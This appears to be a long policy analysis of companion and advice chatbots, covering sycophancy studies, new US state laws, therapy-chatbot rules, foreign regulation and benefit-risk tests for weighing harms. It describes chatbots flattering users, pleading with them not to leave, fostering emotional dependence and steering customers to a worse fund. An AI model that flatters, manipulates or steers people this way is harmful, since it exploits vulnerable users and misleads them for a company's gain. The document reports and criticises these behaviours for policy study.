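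GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor in all six of OpenAI's test categories for under-18s, including emotional reliance. The tests evaluate the models' replies in hard cases. OpenAI's launch announcement has no data on whether teenagers sleep better, feel less dependent or talk to their parents more.

### Making advice safer

Follow-up questions from a chatbot could draw out the details that many users in the British medical trial omitted, but OpenAI's figures on such questions don't show that patients make better decisions. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the number of questions the chatbot asked had no clear link to how far people moved from their first leaning. People moved further when the chatbot stated more facts and gave a larger share of opposing arguments. However, the tasks in that experiment included all the necessary information, which a patient's first message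 often lacks.

General disclaimers do little. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), warning people that AI content might be inaccurate didn't substantially reduce their trust in it. Some took the warning as a sign of honesty, and those used to AI products may have stopped noticing it. A warning that accompanies every answer can't help anyone tell good answers from bad ones. A specific statement such as "I can't tell reflux from a heart problem by text" is more useful because it identifies what the chatbot can't determine and gives a reason to tell the man to phone an emergency line.

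Users can check an answer against its sources, but only if they open the sources, and a long list may make a wrong answer look well researched. Referrals to professionals can also fail, because if the chatbot recommends a doctor for every sore throat, people may ignore the recommendation when it matters. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* includes designs that ask people to decide for themselves before they see the AI's suggestion, or that delay the suggestion by 30 seconds. A delay might suit an investment decision, but someone with chest pain should get an answer immediately.

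### When users prefer the old behaviour

Companies have a commercial reason to hesitate to reduce sycophancy, since a small majority of people chose the sycophantic adviser when they could compare it with others. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that users considered an extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The researchers also tested 102 other models and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. They suggest that current models may already flatter users about as much as users like. If so, companies have little reason to add flattery but would still lose some goodwill by removing it.

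The usual reply is that preferences change. Kirk and colleagues found that people gradually warmed to less social models while the appeal of friendlier ones faded, so a company that kept a less social model despite early complaints might lose few users. The appeal of flattery may not fade in the same way. Over three weeks, people in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot, and this feeling grew faster than with the neutral one. They also kept rating its conversations as more helpful.

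The two trials are hard to reconcile, because Kirk's friendlier models were also more sycophantic, yet people felt less understood by them as the month went on. Kirk's participants talked to the chatbot every weekday, and half of them discussed policy, whereas Ibrahim's talked every other day about personal dilemmas. Talking less often may have given Ibrahim's participants less chance to tire of the chatbot, and discussing personal dilemmas may have given them more reason to value its support.

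A company could let users choose a chatbot's tone but not its judgments. A chatbot can tell someone that she owes her sister an apology and still be understanding and easy to talk to, which is much of what drew people to the sycophantic adviser. Some users would leave anyway because they want the chatbot to agree with them.

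## Laws and regulators

A company can reverse safety changes to its chatbot if it starts losing users, so some governments now require such changes by law. Twelve US states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law by July 2026, according to *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse).

The rules are easier to compare when applied to one product, so this section uses an imaginary companion app called Pim. Users chat with a friendly character that remembers what they wrote last week, messages them in the evening if they haven't been in touch, and pleads with them a little to stay when they say goodbye. Adults and teenagers use it, many to talk about their moods, and the company has annual revenue of $20 million.

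### Disclosure and crisis duties

California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. It covers any AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Pim clearly qualifies. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) points out that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on how the company markets it, so ChatGPT probably qualifies too. It is still uncertain whether the law covers some general chatbots, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that much may depend on what counts as a "sustained" relationship.

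Pim's company must tell users that the character is AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It can't run the chatbot without a published protocol for preventing suicidal content and for referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that Pim is AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps against sexually explicit content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

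The word "knows" weakens the protections for minors, because a company that never asks users their age has to provide those protections to almost nobody. New York's earlier law on AI companions has similar rules, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. The crisis protocols are probably more useful than the disclosures, since a label saying "This chatbot is AI" had no detectable effect when researchers tested it.

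From July 2027, companies must also tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. The number will be hard to interpret. If Pim reports 400 referrals one year and 900 the next, its users may be in more distress, its software may have become better at detecting distress, or it may simply have more users. The law doesn't require companies to report how many users they had or what happened to users after a referral.

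### New York's twelve prohibited features

New York has since gone much further with S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), the text of the law, covers any generative AI system that people can converse with and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". That includes every general assistant. The law exempts internal business tools, as well as customer service bots and research or technical aids that can't respond on other topics.

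The law prohibits companies from giving anyone under 18 a chatbot that does any of the following:

- suggests that it is human, alive or able to feel human emotions, even as a fictional character
- claims a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority
- offers personal opinions or makes emotional appeals
- flatters the user
- asks about or comments on the user's emotions, beyond responding directly to a message
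- uses health or personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session
- deceives minors about being a machine without feelings
- simulates companionship in some other way that the attorney general identifies by regulation
- promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
- encourages secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from professionals or suitable adults
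- puts engagement ahead of its own safety rules
- produces or facilitates sexually explicit material

Pim would need a separate version for teenagers, without its human-like character, long memory or pleading. But the list also covers some things that seem harmless. A 16-year-old practising French with a chatbot that plays a waiter is talking to a fictional human. If she asks a chatbot which draft of her essay is better, "I prefer the second" sounds like a personal opinion, while "the second is clearer" probably doesn't.

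The New York law's memory rule could make a chatbot less safe. Suppose a boy mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday and sends an ambiguous message on Wednesday. A chatbot that considered Monday's message would be using health information from an earlier session, and the law has no exception for safety. GPT-6 Astra can already combine such signals across conversations.

The rule against flattery has no threshold either, and every general assistant probably breaks it sometimes. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, but the text doesn't define how to count violations. If Pim sent New York teenagers a million replies a day and one in 10,000 was flattering, counting each flattering reply would give 100 violations, or up to $2.5 million a day. A court might instead treat all the flattery as a single unsafe feature.

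In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media calls the law "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country". Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The attorney general can write regulations to clarify the doubtful categories and is well placed to do so, having helped write the bill, according to Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026).

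New York also closes the loophole that SB 243 leaves for companies that don't ask about age. Its law defines a covered minor as someone the company actually knows to be under 18, but a company may offer the features prohibited for minors only after checking that the user is not one. Fox Rothschild explains that companies must therefore rely on age assurance, meaning any method of estimating or checking a user's age. A company can accept a user's statement that they are a minor, but it must verify a claim to be an adult. It must offer more than one method, including at least one that doesn't rely on government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company, and it must delete the information collected afterward.

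### California's Adam's Law

On 10 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI. The law requires companies to find out users' ages or treat everyone as a child. According to Eichen and Leong, operating systems will collect a user's age when someone sets up an account, and apps will receive an age bracket such as 13 to 15. For website users, the state's draft rules allow methods such as estimating age from a face or checking identification.

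If Pim excludes children, its only new duties are to check ages and publish a description of how it does so. If it admits them, it has many more duties from July 2027. *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires the company to assess the risks of a new or substantially changed chatbot before releasing it. The company must evaluate whether the chatbot could cause physical, financial or severe psychological harm, invade privacy or discriminate unlawfully, and take reasonable steps to reduce any risks it finds.

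It must also take reasonable measures to prevent fourteen behaviours. These include claiming to have feelings, simulating romantic interest, discouraging breaks, encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support, and asking for money to keep the relationship going. Pim would be doing the last of these if it told a 14-year-old that it would be lonely unless she upgraded.

| What Pim does with a 15-year-old | New York, from January 2027 | California, from July 2027 |
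|---|---|---|
| Claims to have missed her | Prohibits it | Requires reasonable measures to prevent it |
| Praises an ordinary essay | Prohibits any flattery | Covers only excessive, disproportionate praise |
| Brings up last week's worry | Prohibits it | Turns memory off unless a parent turns it on |
| Sends a notification | No specific rule | Turns notifications off unless a parent turns them on |
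| Chats for three hours | No specific rule | Ends the session after one hour unless a parent changes the limit |

California also limits total use to two hours a day by default, and these settings stay in place if the child has no linked parent account. Companies can offer chatbots with memory to 16- and 17-year-olds if they add safeguards. Unlike New York, California lets a chatbot remember whatever it needs to keep a child safe.

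The law requires independent audits every two years from 2029, but exempts companies with revenue under $500 million until 2032. Pim won't need an audit for years, and most apps built for companionship probably won't either. If those apps encourage the strongest attachments, the exemption seems to spare the companies that most need auditing. Auditors will check whether a company has followed its policies and describe how it tested its safeguards, but the public will see only a high-level summary.

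Earlier drafts of the law, published by CalMatters (2026), were stronger and included punitive damages and a yearly public report on the audits by the attorney general. The final law lets prosecutors seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue, as can a parent, but emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress.

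The timetable also seems to have a gap. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, apparently from 1 January 2027, but most of its own duties towards children don't begin until 1 July. If so, for the first half of 2027 California will not require Pim to remind teenagers to take breaks.

### Therapy: a ban, a set of conditions and the FDA

Illinois and Utah passed nearly opposite laws on AI therapy in 2025. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* allows only licensed professionals to provide or advertise therapy. They can use AI for tasks such as billing and keeping notes, but need the client's written consent if the notes come from a recorded session. The AI can't talk to clients as a therapist would, detect their emotions or decide on their treatment. Violations can cost up to $10,000 each. Nevada's similar ban carries fines of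 up to $15,000, according to the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board.

The Illinois law exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. Pim could probably keep operating there if its advertisements didn't mention therapy, even if users told it about their panic attacks every night. Therabot's developers could not offer it to the public there as therapy, although it is one of the few generative chatbots that have relieved depression in a trial. The ban stops companies from passing off untested products as therapists, but it may also push people towards general chatbots that were never designed as treatments.

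Utah permits mental health chatbots but regulates them. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) apply if a company presents its chatbot as able to provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe that it can. So avoiding the word "therapy" might not be enough to exempt Pim. The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before first use, when a user returns after a week or more, and whenever a user asks. The company can't sell users' messages or use them to target advertisements for other products. It can be fined up to $2,500 for each violation.

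The state also offers companies a defence against claims that their chatbot practises without a licence. To qualify, a company must file a safety policy, involve licensed therapists in development, and put users' mental health ahead of engagement and profit. The policy must also describe how the company tests that the chatbot poses no greater risk than a licensed therapist. That standard is sensible, but trials to date are far too small to show that a chatbot meets it for rare harms such as suicide.

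The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if the maker intends it to treat or diagnose a condition. Slides from the FDA (2025) contrast an app that gives motivational tips, which isn't a device, with software that provides behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders, which the agency regulates. If Pim's company markets the app only as a friend, it will probably stay outside these rules. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) argues that many companies use words like "wellness" and "companionship" to avoid regulation, and that regulators should look at what a chatbot does, whatever its maker calls it.

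In November 2025, the FDA asked its advisers about a hypothetical prescription chatbot for people with depression. RAPS reports that the advisers hesitated to recommend it without a clinician's oversight for higher-risk patients, including children and people at risk of suicide. They also had concerns about selling such a chatbot without a prescription. Moen (2026), in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, found that none of the 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of authorised AI devices in late September 2026 was a generative AI product for a mental health condition.

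The FDA has not settled how to regulate generative AI devices. In August 2026, it asked for views on how to assess them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). Its discussion paper considers how independently a device acts and how much a wrong output would matter, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). A chatbot that treats suicidal patients by itself would rank high on both. Patients, healthcare providers and companies sent hundreds of comments, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) reports second-hand that a pilot lets some devices reach patients before their makers have proved them safe.

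In California, Adam's Law requires companies to keep companion chatbots from trying to diagnose or treat a child unless the chatbot is an FDA-regulated device built for that purpose. Generative therapy chatbots for teenagers will have no clear legal route in the state until the FDA authorises one.

### Broad bans on manipulation

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulation since February 2025. To show that Pim's pleading goodbyes break the ban, a regulator would have to prove four things:

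1. Pim uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, people make decisions that they would not otherwise have made.
4. Those decisions cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to.

The pleading might well meet the first condition. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, for example when a model learned it by exploiting human feedback in training. Significant harm is much harder to prove. Most users lose only ten minutes, though someone who stays up night after night could be fired.

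A related ban covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It also applies only to significant harm, but under the Act that harm can build up over time, which better suits a case about dependence. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. There seems to be no published decision fining the maker of a companion chatbot under Article 5, so nobody knows how much proof regulators or courts will demand.

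China regulates companion chatbots directly through interim measures on human-like AI services, which took effect in July 2026. The measures require reminders after two hours of continuous use and prohibit companies from obstructing users who want to leave, so Pim's goodbyes could break the rules without proof of harm. Companies also can't offer minors virtual partners or relatives. The December 2025 draft included a requirement that companies assess users' emotions and dependence, which could help them intervene early but would require them to monitor private conversations more closely.

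Italy used privacy law against Luka, the company behind Replika. In February 2023, the country's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data because of the risks to minors and emotionally fragile people. In 2025, it fined Luka €5 million for failings that included inadequate age checks and the lack of a proper legal basis for using the data, and opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained its model. A regulator using privacy law has something concrete to prove, but such a case would do little about the pleading if Pim's company handled users' data lawfully and checked their ages.

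### Federal action in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, for instance if Pim's website promised without any basis that the app was safe for teenagers. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to provide information for a study of how their companion chatbots affect children. The orders did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

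The FTC opened a consumer protection probe in the summer of 2026. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The probe covers more than companionship, and its outcome is still open. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their own consumer protection laws.

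Federal bills have made less progress than state ones. The GUARD Act, which senators from both parties introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks. A year later, Levy said that Congress was doing little to regulate AI and that President Trump had warned states not to regulate it either. Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for a federal law that would override many state AI laws, but not state child safety rules. If Congress passed such a law, New York's rules for minors would be less likely to be overridden than the Illinois ban on AI therapy, which also covers adults.

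### Objections on speech, privacy and access to help

The US Constitution restricts laws that limit speech because of its content. New York's ban on personal opinions seems to depend on content, and a teenager may have a right to read what a chatbot writes. *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379* (Sepe, 2026), a letter from a technology industry group, argues that the bill should cover only children under 13 and that its vague definitions would discourage useful AI for young people. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state hadn't shown that the games caused them harm.

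Supporters can reply that these laws regulate how a product behaves and leave people free to discuss almost any subject. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites, so age checks can be lawful even when they burden adults. But that case concerned material that states may already keep from children, which doesn't include flattery. Rules against chatbots encouraging self-harm or pretending to be human are probably easier to defend than New York's rules on opinions and flattery. The Garcia case settled before a higher court could decide whether a chatbot's output is protected speech.

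Business groups also object to how much New York's law covers. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* said an earlier draft would cover homework tutors and accessibility tools. The final exemptions may cover a program that can only tutor, but not a general assistant that a student uses for algebra. Business groups were slightly more favorable to California's bill. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) opposed an early draft but called it "an important step in the right direction".

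Age checks raise a privacy problem because adults have to take them too. A woman who wants to talk to Pim about a miscarriage may not want to scan her face first, and a company that collects identity documents becomes a target for hackers. New York reduces the risk by requiring companies to delete the information after the check, and California's app signal reveals only an age bracket. But neither state can rule out a leak, and a 15-year-old can still get around the check by borrowing an adult's phone.

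Teenagers sometimes need privacy from their parents. If a company decides that a child is at imminent risk of suicide, California lets it either alert a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. The duty to alert a parent doesn't apply if doing so could put the child in serious danger, which matters when a parent is the cause of the child's distress.

Strict rules may also cut children off from help. Many children who use AI talk to it about their feelings or personal problems. The cheapest way for Pim's company to comply may be to exclude everyone under 18. Newsom raised this concern in 2025 when he vetoed *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (California Legislature, 2025), which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, among other things. Teenagers whom Pim turned away might talk to a friend or a school counsellor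 instead, or they might move to an app whose maker ignores the law.

Adam's Law partly addresses this objection by expressly allowing age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying. There is also little evidence that chatbots help distressed children, since the main trials of therapy chatbots left children out. A state that restricts chatbots may therefore lose less benefit than it seems, but the lack of trials also makes it hard to show how much harm the restrictions will prevent.

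### Effects so far

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether any of these chatbot laws has left users better off. New York's ban and Adam's Law aren't in force yet, and the first reports under SB 243 will include the number of referrals but not what happened to users afterwards. The best-documented consequence of a regulator's action is the distress some Replika users felt when the app abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's 2023 order.

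Time limits have a longer record in video games. In 2019, China restricted minors to 90 minutes of play on most days. Zendle and colleagues (2023) found no credible sign that heavy play became less common afterwards (*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*). Their data didn't separate minors from adults, which could have hidden an effect, but the result is a reason not to assume California's two-hour limit will work.

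The staggered start dates give researchers a chance to find out. They could survey teenagers in New York and in a state without such a law, before and after January 2027, and compare the changes:

effect of the law = change in New York − change in the other state

Suppose the share of teenagers who feel dependent on a chatbot falls from 10% to 6% in New York and from 10% to 9% in the other state. The estimated effect of the law would be a drop of 3 percentage points, assuming nothing else had changed in only one of the states. Companies could spoil the comparison by changing their chatbots nationwide, which may be simpler than running a separate version for New York. Teenagers in both states would then get the same chatbot, and a difference of zero would not show whether the law had helped them.

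## Weighing benefit against harm case by case

New York's law prohibits chatbots from flattering teenagers, whether or not the flattery does any harm. Under older parts of US law, regulators and judges weigh a product's harms against its benefits before restricting it. They developed these tests for pushy salesmen, dangerous machinery and medical devices, but the tests also suit chatbots.

### Unfair business practices

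Under the U.S. Code (2018), the FTC can declare a business practice unfair only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The practice causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
2. Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

Congress added this wording in 1994, but the FTC had already explained the conditions in a policy statement in 1980.

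Pim, the imaginary companion app, pleads with users to stay when they say goodbye. According to the FTC, substantial injury usually means lost money or a risk to health or safety, and emotional harm isn't ordinarily enough. Making users feel guilty probably wouldn't count as substantial injury, but keeping them awake until they became ill might. Losing ten minutes is trivial for one person, but the FTC can also act on a small harm to many people.

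Users could avoid the injury by closing the app, but the FTC relies on consumers to protect themselves only if the seller hasn't obstructed their choice. Its examples of obstruction include dance studio salesmen who refused to let a customer leave the room without signing a contract, and sellers of fraudulent cures to seriously ill cancer patients. Pim's pleading is a much milder version of the salesmen's tactic, since a user can always put the phone down, but lonely people may find the pleading hard to resist.

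The pleading has few benefits to weigh against its harm, since the wellness app Flourish works without it. The FTC also considers the burdens of a remedy, including weaker incentives to innovate, but removing a few manipulative replies is a small burden. The hardest part of the case would be proving substantial injury. If the FTC succeeded, it could order the company to stop the pleading without requiring changes to the rest of the app.

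### Defective designs

In 1970 Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader on a California building site when its load seemed to tip. He jumped off, and falling lumber hit him. He argued that the loader should have had stabilising arms, a roll bar and seat belts. The manufacturer's experts replied that seat belts would have made it harder to get out in an emergency.

Tobriner (1978), in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co*, held for the California Supreme Court that a product's design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's benefits do not outweigh its dangers. In weighing benefits against dangers, a jury can consider how serious and how likely the danger is, whether a safer design is feasible, what that design would cost, and what drawbacks it would have.

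Once the injured person has shown that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. Tobriner put the burden there because the manufacturer knows most about the alternatives. Reasonable care is no defence, since the jury is judging the product, not the company's conduct. In many other states, the injured person has a heavier burden and must show that a reasonable alternative design existed.

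McGuireWoods, a US law firm, asks whether a "safer" algorithm is simply a less effective one. The trial by Kirk and colleagues offers a partial answer for companion chatbots. People found less relationship-seeking models just as helpful but less engaging at first, and a company could argue that its customers pay for engaging companionship. Some safety features also carry risks of their own. New York's limit on chatbots' memory, for example, could hide warning signs.

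How far this test applies to chatbots is unsettled. Courts have often limited product liability to physical goods, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026). In the Garcia case, the judge treated Character.AI as a product for claims about design defects, such as the alleged lack of age checks, but dismissed the parts of claims based on what the chatbot expressed. Sycophancy is hard to classify under this ruling because it comes from how a company trains its model but reaches the user only as words.

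### Medical devices

The FDA weighs benefits against risks before a new kind of device goes on sale. Its *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019) explains how. Reviewers consider what kind of benefit the device offers, how large it is, how likely a patient is to get it and how long it lasts. They do the same for harms, and for a diagnostic device they include the consequences of false alarms and missed cases. They then consider how certain the evidence is, what risks patients are willing to accept, what other treatments exist, and whether warnings or restrictions would reduce the risk.

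One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an implant for people with a severe chronic condition who have tried everything else. It has a 75% chance of helping substantially, and the surgery has a 1% chance of killing the patient. The agency would probably approve it, partly because these patients have so few alternatives, and could require specially trained surgeons. A 1% risk of death would be hard to justify for a mild condition that other treatments relieve.

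The agency generally disregards purely theoretical risks. It doesn't accept isolated case reports as proof that a device is safe or effective, but may use them to identify a device whose safety is in question. The published cases of chatbot users with delusions deserve about the same weight, which is enough to question a chatbot's safety but not to settle the question.

| Test | When it applies | Who must prove what |
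|---|---|---|
| Unfairness | When a practice causes injury or is likely to | The FTC must prove all the conditions |
| Defective design, in California | After an injury | The injured person must prove that the design caused it; the maker must then prove that the benefits outweigh the dangers |
| FDA review | Before sale | The maker must show that the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks |

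When there is little evidence, the burden of proof can decide the outcome. A companion app whose long-term effects are unknown would probably survive an unfairness case, but it would fail an FDA review if one were required.

### A formula for net benefit

None of these tests comes with a calculation, but a simple one helps to show what a verdict depends on. For each group of users:

net benefit = number of people × [(chance of benefit × size of benefit) − (chance of harm × size of harm) − value of the help they would otherwise have had]

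Adding up the groups gives the total. The last term, the good each person would have got without the chatbot, is easy to forget. If a chatbot does someone 3 units of good but replaces a chat with a neighbour that would have done 4, that person is worse off.

In this illustrative example, a company offers a companion feature to 100,000 adults for a year. The unit is a "good day", a day that goes clearly better than it otherwise would have, and harms are counted in good days lost.

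This example uses a number needed to harm of 11, the figure Kirk and colleagues' trial found for the pattern of liking an AI less while feeling sadder about losing it. At that rate, 100,000 users would include about 9,100 more people with the pattern. The pattern isn't itself an injury, so the example also needs an assumption about how many of these people come to real harm.

| Value | People with friends or family to talk to | Isolated people | Basis |
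|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 90,000 | 10,000 | Assumed |
| Chance of benefit | 30% | 60% | Assumed |
| Size of benefit | 4 good days | 10 good days | Assumed |
| Chance that the feature causes the pattern | 1 in 11 | 1 in 11 | Trial, assumed to hold for both groups and for a year |
| Share of those people who come to real harm | 10% | 10% | Assumed |
| Size of harm | 55 good days | 55 good days | Assumed |
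| Value of other help | 1 good day | 1 good day | Assumed |

The expected harm per user is 1/11 × 0.10 × 55 = 0.5 good days. The totals are then:

People with friends or family: 90,000 × (1.2 − 0.5 − 1) = −27,000

Isolated people: 10,000 × (6 − 0.5 − 1) = +45,000

Overall, the feature adds 18,000 good days. Changing one assumption at a time shows how fragile that verdict is.

| Change | Total good days |
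|---|---|
| None | +18,000 |
| Number needed to harm is 23 | +44,000 |
| 20% of people with the pattern come to real harm | −32,000 |
| People with friends or family would otherwise have gained 1.5 good days | −27,000 |
| Isolated people who benefit gain 5 good days | −12,000 |

The total depends most on what people with friends or family would have done without the chatbot. If they would have gained 1.2 good days instead of 1, the benefit disappears. Nobody has measured this in good days, but students who texted a fellow student for two weeks became less lonely than those who texted a chatbot, so the figure could easily be higher than 1. The conclusion also changes if about 14% of people with the pattern come to real harm, and no study has followed such people long enough to find out.

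Even the trial's figure is uncertain, because everyone in the comparison group used a chatbot too. The number needed to harm compared with having no chatbot is unknown, and if it were 8 or lower, the total would be negative.

By these figures, the company would do better to offer the feature only to isolated people. The total would rise to 45,000 good days, and the number of people who came to real harm would fall from about 900 to 90. The FDA can similarly restrict a device to a subgroup. In practice, a company can't easily tell who is isolated, and isolated people may be more vulnerable. In this example, though, their risk would have to be ten times as high to cancel out their benefit.

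### When the total isn't enough

In the example, the average user gains about a fifth of a good day, while about 900 people lose 55 good days each. An average gain can hide even worse outcomes. Suppose a feature gives 100,000 people one good day each, but one user dies who would otherwise have lived another 40 years. Counting the death as 14,600 lost days still leaves a net gain of more than 85,000 good days.

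But the formula compares the feature with having no feature. If a crisis check that nobody else would notice could have prevented the death, the fair comparison is with the same feature plus the check, and by that standard the company did badly. A jury would make this comparison when considering a safer alternative design, but a company leaves it out if it reports only its average user's satisfaction.

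Some harms should therefore be subject to a limit even if the system's total benefits outweigh its total harms. This applies when the harm is grave and irreversible, the person cannot avoid it, and the company can prevent it without burdening everyone else much. Examples include helping a suicidal person plan their death and telling a psychotic patient to stop taking medication. If a chatbot pleads with a user not to leave and the user loses ten minutes, that harm should be weighed against the benefits in the ordinary way.

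Strict limits can also do harm. A chatbot that ended the conversation at the first mention of suicide would never suggest a method, but it might cut off support for someone like the students who said Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. It is better to prohibit specific behaviour, such as supplying a method or discouraging someone from seeking help, than to ban the subject.

### Five cases

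| Use | Benefit shown | Harm shown | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom advice | Most users call it helpful, but in a large trial they decided no better than people using other sources | Missed emergencies in tests on written cases | Real patients using current models |
| Therapy under supervision | Moderate short-term relief of depression | Little, in small trials that excluded people at high risk | Rare harms and dependence |
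| Companionship for adults | Less loneliness within minutes | More loneliness after a month in one trial, and signs of dependence in another | Isolated adults |
| Companionship for minors | None in the main trials, which recruited adults | Deaths and other serious harms alleged in lawsuits | Trials and long-term studies of children |
| Financial advice from a seller's chatbot | Far more good choices when it promotes the better fund | Far more bad choices when it promotes the worse one | Real customers and large sums |

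The verdict on symptom advice depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm. In the earlier example of 100 people with a tight chest, the cautious chatbot sent 20 people to hospital needlessly but caught the 5 heart problems that the other chatbot missed. The cautious chatbot does less harm if missing a heart problem is more than four times as bad as a needless trip to hospital, and most people would say it is far worse than that. A suitable safeguard is for the chatbot to ask about warning signs before reassuring anyone, and to send people to emergency care even when a serious problem is fairly unlikely. A ban would mostly push people back to search engines, which did about as well as chatbots in the British trial. Explaining a diagnosis a doctor has already made needs much less caution.

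Therapy chatbots supervised by clinicians have the best evidence of benefit, but their value depends heavily on the alternative. Someone who would otherwise wait six months for a therapist has much more to gain than someone with an appointment next week. It makes sense to allow these chatbots for adults with mild or moderate depression if clinicians review alarming messages and the company follows up everyone who starts, including those who drop out. A company that removes the clinicians can no longer rely on trials of the supervised version, because it is selling a different treatment.

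For adult companionship, the evidence is too evenly balanced to justify a ban. Restrictions should target features that add to dependence without adding much benefit. The easiest to give up is pleading with users who try to say goodbye. Reducing relationship-seeking behaviour is harder, because Kirk and colleagues found that enjoyment and attachment peaked at the same moderate level of it, so a company that lowered that level would lose some of what users like. A reasonable compromise is to make companions less relationship-seeking by default, let adults change that setting, and have companies give users notice before altering or closing a companion.

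The case for restriction is stronger for minors, because a 13-year-old is much less able than an adult to avoid the harm. The FTC has long treated children's safety this way, and one of its examples of unfairness is a company that distributed free razor blades in a way that let small children get hold of them. AI systems should not simulate romance with minors, claim to have feelings or plead with them to stay, because no trial has shown a benefit and the harm could be grave. Homework help, health information and crisis referrals should remain available, since some children have nobody else safe to ask.

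The seller's chatbot is the clearest case for a prohibition. In the fund experiment, picking the worse fund for the largest purchase cost an investor about 2% of the money. Suppose a bank has a million customers who each invest £1,000, so the wrong choice costs £20. If the bank's chatbot promoted the worse fund and shifted the same share of customers as in the experiment, 285,000 more would choose badly and lose £5.7 million in total. Each loss would be small, but many people would bear it. They couldn't reasonably avoid it, since they can't see the chatbot's instructions, and they gain nothing from the steering itself.

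Disclosing the conflict of interest didn't help investors in the experiment, so the rule should apply to the recommendation itself. A bank could use a chatbot to sell its funds but could not instruct it to recommend a fund that is worse for the customer. Regulators could enforce this by testing the chatbot with invented customers for whom the right recommendation is known. The rule would be harder to apply to products such as insurance, where even experts may disagree about which policy is best.

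### Precaution, autonomy and staged release

People who agree on these facts can still disagree about what to do while the gaps in the evidence remain. Supporters of precaution want companies to show that a product is safe before selling it, because a launch can be delayed but a death can't be undone. But people who would have benefited lose out during the wait, and case reports don't record those who stayed lonely because an app was unavailable. The FDA recognises this harm and may accept more uncertainty about a new device when patients have few alternatives. Precaution therefore suits children's companion apps better than therapy apps for adults who can't get a therapist.

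Year-long trials could change the mind of someone who supports keeping companion apps from teenagers. Researchers could randomly offer some teenagers an app with safeguards and compare their sleep, mood and friendships with those of teenagers who weren't offered it. If the first group did no worse, and close monitoring found few serious incidents, keeping the app from other teenagers would be hard to justify. An ethics committee might reasonably insist on starting with older teenagers and clinical supervision.

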